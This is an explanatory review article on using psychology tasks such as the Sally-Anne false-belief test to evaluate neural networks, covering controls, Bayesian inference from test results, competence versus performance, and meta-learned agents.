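# Cognitive psychology tasks as tests of neural networks, including theory of mind in meta-learned agents

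## What it means to give a network a psychology task

A cognitive task is a controlled test from psychology in which the pattern of a subject's responses reveals a particular mental ability. Psychologists built such tasks for adults, infants and animals, whose mental processes nobody can observe directly. AI researchers now give the same tasks, or close adaptations, to neural networks and infer from a network's behaviour whether it has the ability. Much of this work concerns theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what others will do. The networks tested in this work range from small ones that learn to predict other agents to the large language models of 2026.

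### The Sally-Anne test

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story, usually acted out with dolls. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child who has been watching where Sally will look for her chocolate. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know what the child knows, that the chocolate is now in the box. Four-year-olds tend to give that answer, and younger children tend to say the box.

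This is a false-belief test, which measures whether the subject expects someone to act on a belief the subject knows is wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first one in 1983, about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate from a cupboard to a drawer. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified it for children with autism in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, and their version became the standard.

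The belief has to be false because otherwise a child could predict where Sally will search from the chocolate's location, without thinking about her mind. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces this argument to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. When the chocolate is moved out of the basket behind Sally's back, its location and her belief lead to different predictions. A child who says "the basket" is supposed to have understood that Sally's search will depend on where she believes the chocolate is, not where it really is.

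One correct answer does not show that a child has attributed a belief to anyone. The child could say "the basket" out of a habit of naming the first hiding place. Or the child could reason that Sally did not see the move, that people who haven't seen something get it wrong, and that Sally will therefore go to the wrong place. With only two containers, the wrong place has to be the basket.

The true-belief version of the story exposes both rules. The only change is that Sally watches Anne move the chocolate, so the right answer becomes the box. In many versions Sally still leaves afterwards and returns, which keeps the two stories parallel.

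| How the subject arrives at an answer | False-belief story | True-belief story |
|---|---|---|
| Names the place where the chocolate is | box (wrong) | box (right) |
| Names the first hiding place | basket (right) | basket (wrong) |
| Assumes that a person who cannot see the chocolate will go to the wrong place | basket (right) | basket (wrong), if Sally has left and returned |
| Works out what Sally believes | basket (right) | box (right) |

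Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) explain in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* that psychologists originally introduced the true-belief story to check whether three-year-olds who failed the false-belief story had simply failed to follow the plot. Mostly they had not, since they passed the true-belief story. Surprisingly, children start to fail the true-belief story from about age four, just when they begin to pass the false-belief one, and they recover only at around eight to ten.

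The developmental psychologist W. V. Fabricius concludes that children of four to six do not yet attribute beliefs and rely on the rule in the third row of the table. Schidelko and Rakoczy think that children this age do attribute beliefs, but that the question confuses them because its answer is so obvious that they suspect a trick. They tested 165 children aged four to seven to distinguish the two accounts. In the most informative condition, one character had seen the move and another had not, which gave the adult a reason to ask about the first character. That character still left and came back, so children using the rule should have answered incorrectly, but the children answered the questions about both characters well.

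Fabricius replied that the youngest children in this condition had performed at chance. In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) answer that his figure includes children who had failed an earlier false-belief screening. They report that among the children who had passed it, every age group got at least 75 per cent right. I don't consider the matter closed, because they describe the decisive comparison as exploratory.

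Another control, the false-photograph task, does not require reasoning about anyone's mind. Someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail both this task and the Sally-Anne test, so their trouble may have little to do with beliefs. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the Sally-Anne test, which Bloom and German take as a sign of a specific difficulty with false beliefs. Schidelko and Rakoczy mention a rival explanation, that autistic subjects have trouble because the people in the stories are unlike them. On either explanation, the two groups give the same wrong answer about Sally for different reasons, and the photograph task is needed to show this.

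### Tasks and benchmarks

Machine learning researchers usually evaluate systems with benchmarks, which are collections of problems that give a total score. Benchmarks are good for ranking systems but poor for finding out how they reached their scores. Suppose a subject hears ten false-belief stories and ten true-belief stories. If it always names the real location of the chocolate, it scores 50 per cent. So does a subject that always names the first hiding place, and so, on average, does one that guesses. Scoring the two kinds of story separately distinguishes all three.

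A cognitive task changes one factor at a time, holds the rest constant, and includes control conditions in which rival explanations predict different results. Voudouris, writing for a Cambridge research programme that tests AI systems with methods from comparative psychology, shows why this is needed with the example of a cat described by the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes. The cat opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing down the thumb-latch. It may have understood the latch, copied people, or found the movement by trial and error. If it understood the latch, it should also be able to open a slightly different one. If it had only associated the movement with a cue such as the colour of the door, it might fail if the door were repainted.

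Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, date this way of working to at least 1868, when the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders timed people's responses to identify stages of mental processing. When one task required everything that another did plus one extra step, he subtracted the response times to estimate how long that step took. Taylor and Taylor argue that a deep neural network poses the same problem as a mind, and that its builders should experiment on its behaviour because they can print out every number inside it and still not understand how it decides.

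### Theory of mind and inverse planning

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) study of a chimpanzee. They said that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and the individual can use them to predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung overhead, lay outside the bars, or were behind a box. In one tape, the box was weighed down with cement blocks. After each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors involved the cement blocks.

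Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that Sarah understood what the person wanted. They could rule out that she matched objects in the photograph to objects in the film, because every object appeared in every scene. But the experiment did not exclude the possibility that she recognised a familiar sequence and picked the next step. She might also have chosen what she would have done herself, in which case she would have attributed a purpose to the person but no knowledge. None of the scenes depended on a mistaken belief, and Dennett responded to this study by calling for a test that did.

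Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Kano et al. (2019) later tracked the eyes of great apes during a film in which an actor went behind a barrier while someone moved and then removed a hidden object. Apes that had learned from experience that the same kind of barrier was opaque looked in advance to where the actor would mistakenly search, while apes without that experience did not. Because all the apes saw the same film, its visible content can't easily explain the difference.

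None of this explains how an observer gets from behaviour to mental states. The most precise proposal is inverse planning: inferring beliefs and desires by asking which ones would make the observed behaviour a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter. Planning leads from a goal to actions, and the observer has to run it backwards, which Bayes' rule makes possible:

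P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the plausibility of the goal before the observer has seen anything. The term before it is the probability that someone with that goal would act in this way. Baker and colleagues calculate this probability for figures moving through simple mazes. Each step carries a penalty, so the best plan is the shortest path, and the figure usually takes the best step. Suppose two goals are equally plausible at first, and a step north has a probability of 0.8 for someone heading to the first goal and 0.2 for someone heading to the second. One step north raises the probability of the first goal from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. In three experiments, models of this kind predicted people's judgments about the moving figures quite accurately.

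In the 2009 models, the figure can see the whole maze, so it can never hold a false belief like Sally's. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped this restriction in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* and modelled how people simultaneously infer what someone wants, believes and has seen.

### The networks

A neural network is a program of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve the outputs. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards for certain outcomes, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text. It can take the Sally-Anne test as a written story, whereas an agent without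 language has to discover what the task is from its rewards.

Partial observability means that an agent sees only part of its surroundings and so can be wrong about the rest. A false-belief test in a simulated world depends on it, because an agent that sees everything has no false beliefs for others to predict.

Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one quickly. For example, if the reward is behind a different door in every game, the network cannot store the answer in its weights, but it can learn how to search and keep track of what it has found. The resulting meta-learned agent adapts to a new task through its internal activity while its weights stay fixed.

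### Psychlab

Psychologists have used neural networks as models of the mind since the 1940s, but most of those models could not take part in the experiments they were meant to explain. They did not work from raw images and could not look at a screen or move a mouse. By the late 2010s, some networks could do these things.

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was an early study in the newer style, from the AI company DeepMind. It drew on research into how people learn words, which had found that they prefer to group objects by shape rather than colour. Image-recognition networks showed the same preference. Its strength varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting point, even though they classified images about equally well.

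A year later, DeepMind's *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) placed a simulated testing room inside a three-dimensional video game. The subject stands in front of a large monitor and responds by looking at things on it. People control their gaze with a mouse, and an artificial agent controls it through its ordinary game actions, so both can take the same test. The researchers were dissatisfied with rich game worlds as tests because success in them usually draws on several abilities at once and allows more than one strategy, which makes it hard to tell what an agent has learned.

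Their main subject was UNREAL, a strong reinforcement-learning agent of the time. The clearest result came from visual search, in which the subject looks for a target among other items and the experimenter varies the number of items. When the target differs only in colour or only in orientation, people find it equally fast regardless of how many items there are. When only a combination of features identifies the target, their response time grows steadily with the number of items. UNREAL and the human observer were both almost perfectly accurate, but UNREAL's response time stayed flat in every condition. The timing shows that they searched differently, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

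UNREAL never rose above chance on three other tasks: judging which way most of the dots in a cloud are drifting, noticing whether a set of shapes has changed after a pause, and tracking several identical moving circles. Leibo and colleagues infer that the agent had trouble combining information over time, although it had a memory component. But they point out that experimenters train monkeys on the dot task in stages, beginning with just fixing their gaze, and UNREAL had no such preparation. Its failure may therefore reflect its training.

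The human data came from only one expert observer, who was one of the paper's authors. Response times were measured in game steps, which depend on the speed of the game, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. UNREAL also learned each task slowly from rewards, as a laboratory monkey does, while a person can start after hearing the instructions. Even so, the experiments led to a practical improvement. UNREAL learned faster about large targets than small ones, so the team gave it a crude version of the eye's fovea, which enlarges the centre of view. Its scores rose on all eight laser-tag games on which they tested the change.

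Others have since built similar laboratories, such as the Animal-AI Environment, in which Voudouris and his colleagues give agents tests from research on animals and preverbal children. A more ambitious proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), would profile AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, including social cognition, using unpublished tasks and a representative sample of adults for comparison. Matthew Botvinick and Shane Legg worked on both this proposal and Psychlab. The proposal deliberately measures what a system can do and leaves aside how it does it, which the search times in Psychlab had helped to explain. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) rejects the use of human tests on AI altogether and calls for tests designed specifically for AI.

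Studies of theory of mind in networks differ in design. Some researchers train agents from scratch and test them on tasks from the animal or human laboratory, including tasks in which an agent must act on what another has seen. Some build observer networks, which learn to predict other agents by watching them; ToMnet, from 2018, is the best known. Others use wordless scenes from infant research, in which one ending should be more surprising to the network than another. Researchers give language models written stories like Sally's, and also interactive tests in which the models have to use what they have inferred about someone. A smaller group of studies examines and alters a network's internal activity to see whether its answers change. Large batteries combine many tasks to compare networks' full response profiles with people's.

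## When behaviour is evidence of an ability

All of these designs produce behaviour, and the researcher has to infer an ability from it. Baker and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer a figure's goal from its movements. The same rule covers this inference, with the ability in place of the goal and a passed test in place of the movements:

P(ability | pass) = P(pass | ability) × P(ability) / P(pass)

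P(ability) is the prior probability that the network has the ability, before anyone tests it. P(pass) is the total probability that the network passes, whether or not it has the ability. A pass is therefore evidence for the ability only to the extent that a network with the ability is more likely to pass than one without it.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a network can attribute false beliefs, and she tests it with stories like Sally's. Suppose also that a network with the ability would pass 95 per cent of the time, and one without it would pass 90 per cent of the time by using a shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on a test without the ability the test targets, such as naming the first hiding place. Out of 1,000 such networks, 200 would have the ability and 190 of those would pass, but 720 of the other 800 would pass too. Of the 910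 passes, 190, or about 21 per cent, would come from networks with the ability, so a pass would raise the researcher's estimate by only about one percentage point.

Now she adds true-belief stories as a control. This makes the test harder, which lowers the pass rate to 85 per cent for networks with the ability and 10 per cent for networks with the shortcut. Now 170 networks with the ability pass and 80 without it do, so a pass raises the probability that a network has the ability from 20 to 68 per cent. Psychologists would say that the second test has better construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

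More stories of the first kind would have been weaker evidence. Even if each pass were independent evidence, ten in a row would raise the researcher's confidence to only about 30 per cent. In reality they would raise it less, because a network that names the first hiding place in one story will probably do so in the next.

The hardest number to estimate is how often a network would pass without the ability, since this depends on shortcuts that nobody may have thought of. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote. Clever Hans was a German horse who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. He could do it without his trainer present, which ruled out cues from the trainer, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.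 The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was reading facial expressions that people made without meaning to, a shortcut that removing the trainer had not excluded.

### Behaviour-matching and computation-matching

Even when a network passes a well-controlled test, the result doesn't show how it did so. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise researchers who treat a network as a model of the mind because its outputs resemble human behaviour or brain activity. They reconstruct the reasoning as follows: if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do; this model correlates with human data; so it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin reject its first premise.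 Researchers can reasonably believe the reverse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. Given that premise, inferring the mechanism from the correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Their example is two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a chip. You can't learn how one works inside by studying the other. Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

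This is correct about proof, but scientists rarely prove things in this sense. Guest and Martin note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy. In the Bayesian version, the clocks are a reason to think that a match could easily occur without a shared mechanism, though how easily depends on what matches. If both clocks also lost a minute a day in cold weather, a shared mechanism would become more likely, because far fewer mechanisms would fit both facts. The search times in Psychlab were informative for the same reason.

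Guest and Martin reply that making an inference probabilistic does not justify it if its premises are false. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. Measuring the melting point of one sample of a chemical element reveals it for all samples, but measuring one piece of wax reveals little about other waxes, because "wax" covers different mixtures. Whether the generalisation is justified depends on facts about the material. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a similar argument in terms of priors. Decades of research have narrowed down how people might solve a task, and psychologists know a good deal about how attention, motivation and memory affect the results. Researchers know much less about the strategies language models might use or how factors such as prompt formatting affect the results. The same answers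 are therefore weaker evidence about how a language model works than about how a person does.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a model "has" theory of mind. It can mean that the model gives the same answers as people (behaviour-matching), or that it also reaches them by the same kind of computation (computation-matching). A more specific claim is that this computation is inverse planning or something close to it. Each claim includes the one before it, so evidence for the first may leave the other two open.

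They explain the difference with multiplication. A model could keep a table of number pairs and their products, and add the right answer whenever it got a problem wrong. Its score would keep rising, but its method would never change, and it would not have learned the procedure that people use for multiplying. Their other example is a robot that takes the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the subject's forehead and watches whether the subject touches its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer has programmed the robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but nobody has to conclude that it recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children. The test is informative about children because hardly anyone thinks they have such a rule built in.

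Hu and colleagues think this distinction explains much of the disagreement about whether language models have theory of mind. Researchers who say they do mostly point to answers that match people's, while those who say they don't mostly alter the test stories to show that the models reach their answers differently from people, so both groups can be right.

Hu and colleagues prefer computation-matching as the goal. Nobody can write a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, but a hypothesis about the computation predicts behaviour in new situations. However, psychologists don't agree on what computation people use. Some propose that people use inverse planning, others that they simulate what they would do themselves, or that they read mental states fairly directly from what they see. A researcher can compare a network with any of these proposals, but a mismatch may mean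 only that the proposal is wrong about people too.

### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

A functionalist would say that an ability is defined by what it does, so having the ability may just mean behaving in a reliable and general way. A digital clock, for example, tells the time even though it has no cogs. Similarly, Wilder holds in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that attributing beliefs to a system is productive if its behaviour is coherent enough for an observer to infer what the system will try to do.

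Millière and Rathkopf (2024) defend a version of this position in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model which solves a problem differently from people has no genuine competence, however well it performs. A network that learns a general procedure for addition can add, even if its procedure differs from the one people use. Their criterion is whether the procedure works on new cases, which a table of memorised sums does not.

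The lookup table is a difficult case for a functionalist who looks only at behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' thought experiment, only a limited set of numbers is relevant, so the table could eventually contain the answer to every question anyone asks. A functionalist who counts only those answers would have to say that the table can multiply. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this by requiring general and flexible computation, but that makes the inside of the system matter. A functionalist who wants to keep to behaviour can instead say that the ability includes what the system would do with numbers nobody has tried. This is a reasonable answer, although no finite test can check it completely.

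The two sides agree about the table and the robot, but disagree about a network that generalises well using a computation that people do not use. They disagree partly about what "ability" means, and the sensible definition depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant will misjudge what its user knows needs reliable behaviour across many situations, while someone who wants to use a network to explain how children come to understand beliefs needs the network's computation to resemble theirs. Evidence about the computation also helps the person assessing the assistant to predict its behaviour in situations that no test has covered.

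### Competence and performance

A system may also fail a test of an ability it has. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do in principle, from performance, what it does on a given test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes the distinction from Noam Chomsky. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" and lose track of sentences with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their attention slips or they can't hold the whole sentence in memory.

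Firestone gives the example of infants, who drop their toys and show no concern about gravity. Infants also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists looked for a measure that did not depend on it. They found that infants stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might have been the obstacle. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Changing the test revealed that the infants had an ability and made it more credible that the chimpanzee lacked one.

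Chomsky's competence refers to knowledge, which some people would not attribute to a machine. Millière and Rathkopf instead define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They observe that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to explain away language models' successes, whereas psychologists also use it to explain failures.

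An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it targets, such as a long memory or knowledge of an unusual word. Such a demand can make failure weaker evidence that the ability is missing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the controlled test from the earlier example uses very long stories, so that a network with the ability passes only 30 per cent of the time, while one without it still passes 10 per cent of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that a network has the ability from 20 per cent to only 16 per cent. In the version with short stories, which 85 per cent of the able networks passed, a failure would have lowered it to 4 per cent.

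Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands affect weaker models more, as they do younger children. They took 13 open language models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and gave each task in two versions. In one grammar test, for example, the more demanding version asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical. The less demanding version compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A model can find the first sentence more probable and still fail to answer a question about the two. The other tasks were predicting the last word of a passage, completing patterns of digits, and solving trick problems such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so what does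 the coat cost? (The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.)

The models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap was usually smaller for larger models. This interaction between size and method was statistically significant on three of the four tasks, but not on the trick problems. The Pythia family of models mostly did not show the pattern. When Hu and Frank followed a single model through its training on two of the tasks, the model's ability showed earlier on the less demanding version.

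Guessing may explain some of the gap between the two versions of the tests with digits and trick problems. The less demanding version let the model choose between given answers, while the other required it to produce one, and a guess is more likely to be right when the answers are given. The grammar test does not have this problem, because both versions involve two sentences and guessing scores 50 per cent on either.

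Task demands can also differ between the people and the networks in a comparison. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models on sentences with nested clauses. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Whether a model shows an ability can also depend on how much computation it does before answering. Millière and Rathkopf mention an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It was given a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to fill the gap in "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". A competing process can also interfere with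 an ability. Small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic first memorise answers and then develop a general method, but the memorised answers continue to hurt their scores on new problems until further training removes them.

It is often unclear whether a demand is auxiliary. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that a language model matched or surpassed people at analogies such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Webb's team replied that the new version required the models to count positions in the alphabet, which they did badly without a tool for running code. But people must also keep track of positions, so one could reasonably count this as part of solving the problem. A similar question arises with Sally, because a network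 that cannot keep track of who saw the chocolate move cannot work out what anyone believes, even though remembering a long plot looks auxiliary.

A defender of a network's ability could excuse every failure by naming another task demand. To prevent this, the defender has to say which demand is responsible, reduce it, and test the network again. If the network still fails, that demand no longer excuses the failure.

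### Fair comparisons and the human yardstick

Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons and describes three ways to make them, mostly from research on image recognition. One is to give the machine human limitations. Tiny changes to a photograph that people don't notice can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, but the network reads the image file directly, while people have to use their eyes. Researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. Those changes made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least when they saw the image briefly.

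Researchers can also do the reverse and give people the machine's limitations. Some networks label a meaningless pattern as a "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a few labels to choose from, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

The third way is to adapt the task to each subject. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses when the piece shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy also collapsed when experimenters chose the pieces to suit networks. It had seemed to decline gradually when the pieces were chosen to suit people.

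Some differences between people and networks remain after this treatment. Nine image-recognition networks could learn to tell whether one shape was inside another, but they stayed at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. People and networks had the same answers to choose from, and the experimenters ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause. Firestone takes this to be a real difference in ability between people and networks of that design.

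These comparisons assume that researchers know how well people do. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that researchers often compare machines with an idealised human. He calls this bias anthropofabulation, which combines defining an ability by its human form with exaggerating how well humans perform. Comparative psychologists have made this mistake with apes, testing children on a parent's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen.

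Buckner's main example for AI is the complaint that networks need millions of training images while a child learns from one. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, at perhaps ten or twelve distinct images a second, and the brain replays the experience during sleep. Buckner estimates that this should count as tens of thousands of examples. The argument is persuasive for images, but most language models still encounter vastly more words than a child does, as Millière (2024) points out in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*.

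Researchers should test people on the same items as neural networks instead of assuming that people would get everything right. Hu and colleagues recommend this for theory of mind, because people also do worse on some of the altered stories that language models get wrong.

Anthropocentric bias means judging other systems by human standards without a good reason. It is the opposite of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to them without enough evidence. Millière and Rathkopf argue that one bias does not cure another, though researchers may be tempted to guard against anthropomorphism by being strict about everything a machine does. They quote the philosopher Elliott Sober: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism."

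### Morgan's canon

C. Lloyd Morgan's canon, a traditional rule against anthropomorphism in comparative psychology, forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one can fairly explain it. According to Buckner, the lower processes usually include reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning, and researchers try to design tasks that animals cannot solve by these means. The canon is very useful as a reason for adding controls, because without them people can mistake a lower process for a higher one, as they did with the horse Clever Hans.

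In Bayesian terms, the canon gives the simpler explanation a higher prior, which may be sensible but cannot replace evidence. Pfungst established the truth about Hans by experiment, and the same experiments could have shown that the horse did arithmetic. If the results are much more likely with the ability than without it, they should eventually outweigh the preference for a simpler explanation. Applying the canon by rote prevents this, because an inventive critic can nearly always find a lower process that would have produced the behaviour.

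The canon is also hard to apply to networks, because Morgan ranked mental processes by their place in evolution and development, and networks have no such history. Memorising thousands of answers is easy for a large network, while counting letters, which is easy for a person, has been surprisingly hard for language models. An explanation that leaves out the ability is also not always simpler overall. One rule about hiding places explains success on false-belief stories, but if a network also passes true-belief stories, stories with several characters and tasks without words, a critic may need a separate rule for each, which would make the single ability the more economical explanation. Primatologists have a similar debate about whether apes read minds or only behaviour.

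### How researchers apply this now

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, also base their advice on a Bayesian framework that makes no assumption about what kind of system is under study. They borrow the term "umwelt" from biology, where it means the world as a particular creature perceives it and acts in it. A language model's umwelt consists largely of text, which affects what researchers should expect of it and which tasks make sense for it. Their practical concerns include answers that vary between runs, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, contamination (test items in the training data), and the effects of turning a visual task into text.

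Mitchell's group found this last problem with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The researchers gave three AI models the grids with a number for each colour, and asked for both the answer and the rule. When their answers were right, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time and the models about 70 per cent. Some of the models' other rules were wrong, and some fitted the examples but used features that the puzzle's designers had meant to be irrelevant, such as the numerical values of the colours.

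Scoring only the answers would have overstated the models' abstract reasoning when the tasks were given as numbers, and sometimes understated it when they were given as pictures. The models did badly on the pictures, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it, for instance because they got the size of the grid wrong. A stated rule does not prove how a model reached its answer, although Mitchell reports that the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced.

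Mitchell also wants AI researchers to repeat and challenge each other's experiments more often. In 2007, psychologists reported that infants preferred a puppet that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed the climber down. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that infants tended to choose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first group replied that the second group's changes to the scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says that such exchanges are rare in AI, where reviewers tend to dismiss this kind of work as incremental.

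Researchers disagree about how much even well-run behavioural tests can show. The ICML talk argues that several explanations of a language model's behaviour will often fit the results equally well, and that examining its internal computations can distinguish between them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which map a network's internal activity onto everyday psychological categories are too fragile to rely on alone, and that researchers need to combine them with severe tests of behaviour in many settings. The two positions are compatible. A pattern inside a network that looks like a belief about Sally is hard to interpret until someone shows that it affects the network's predictions of what she will do.

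## Psychology tasks for agents that have learned how to learn

Unlike UNREAL, which learned each Psychlab task slowly, a meta-learned agent can work out a new task within a few trials. Researchers can therefore give it tasks that measure how people and animals learn.

### Meta-reinforcement learning

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained such agents from rewards, a method they call deep meta-reinforcement learning. Their simplest task resembles a choice between two slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The network is recurrent, which means that its activity on one trial feeds into the next and can carry information forward. Training works as follows:

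1. The program draws two new machines, with payout probabilities chosen at random, and clears the network's internal activity.
2. The network plays for 100 trials. On each trial, its input includes its last choice and the reward that followed.
3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make rewarding choices more likely.
4. The cycle starts again with new machines, 20,000 times in all.

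The researchers then freeze the weights and test the network on 300 new pairs of machines. The training objective is to find the weights w that maximise the average total reward:

E<sub>m∼D</sub> [ r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub> ]

D is the distribution of tasks, m is a task drawn from D, and r<sub>t</sub> is the reward on trial t. The better machine changes from task to task, so the weights can only store a way of finding it.

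With its weights frozen, the network still tried both machines and settled on the better one. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from its input, its performance fell to chance, so it must have been learning from rewards through its activity. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms for this problem, though more than the optimal method.

The learning that occurs in a network's activity can be very different from the learning that shaped its weights. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018) tested a network on a task in which the payouts were sometimes stable and sometimes changed quickly. People revise their estimates faster when payouts are changing, and so did the network. Its learning rate within the task was orders of magnitude higher than the training algorithm's, which was 0.00005.

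The team also adapted an experiment that Harry Harlow published in 1949. A monkey chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and then received a new pair. After long practice, the monkeys guessed on the first trial with each pair and chose correctly from the second trial on. The networks learned to do the same with pictures on a simulated screen, although only 14 of 50 training runs in the 2018 study reached the highest level of performance. ToMnet, an observer network, uses meta-learning to predict the behavior of agents it has not observed before.

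### Why the result approximates Bayesian inference

Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain the link to Bayes' rule with a biologist who has discovered an insect species. She has measured three insects, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. Their average is 14.3 cm. But suppose that the average lengths of species cluster around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Three long insects are then partly a sign of a long species and partly luck. Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by one over its variance, which gives a best estimate of

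(10/9 + 43/4) / (1/9 + 3/4) ≈ 13.8 cm,

where 43 is the sum of the three measurements.

A network can learn this correction without anyone giving it Bayes' rule. It sees measurements from many simulated species drawn from the same distribution, and after each one it outputs a probability distribution q for the next length. Training maximises the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the length that actually came next:

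E [ log q<sub>w</sub>(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) ]

The network receives the same input for every simulated species whose first three measurements were 16, 12 and 15, so it has to give the same answer for all of them. It scores best on average if its answer matches the distribution of the fourth measurements across these species, which is the distribution that Bayes' rule calculates. The same holds for any other sequence of measurements. When the network learns from rewards, a similar argument leads to the strategy that earns the most on average given what the agent can know, including how long to keep exploring.

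The argument assumes a perfectly trained network, one that is large enough to represent the Bayesian answer and whose training has found the right weights. Binz and colleagues say they know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find them. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) therefore tested the argument in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the optimal behaviour. Ten tasks required predictions, and four required choices between two machines. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

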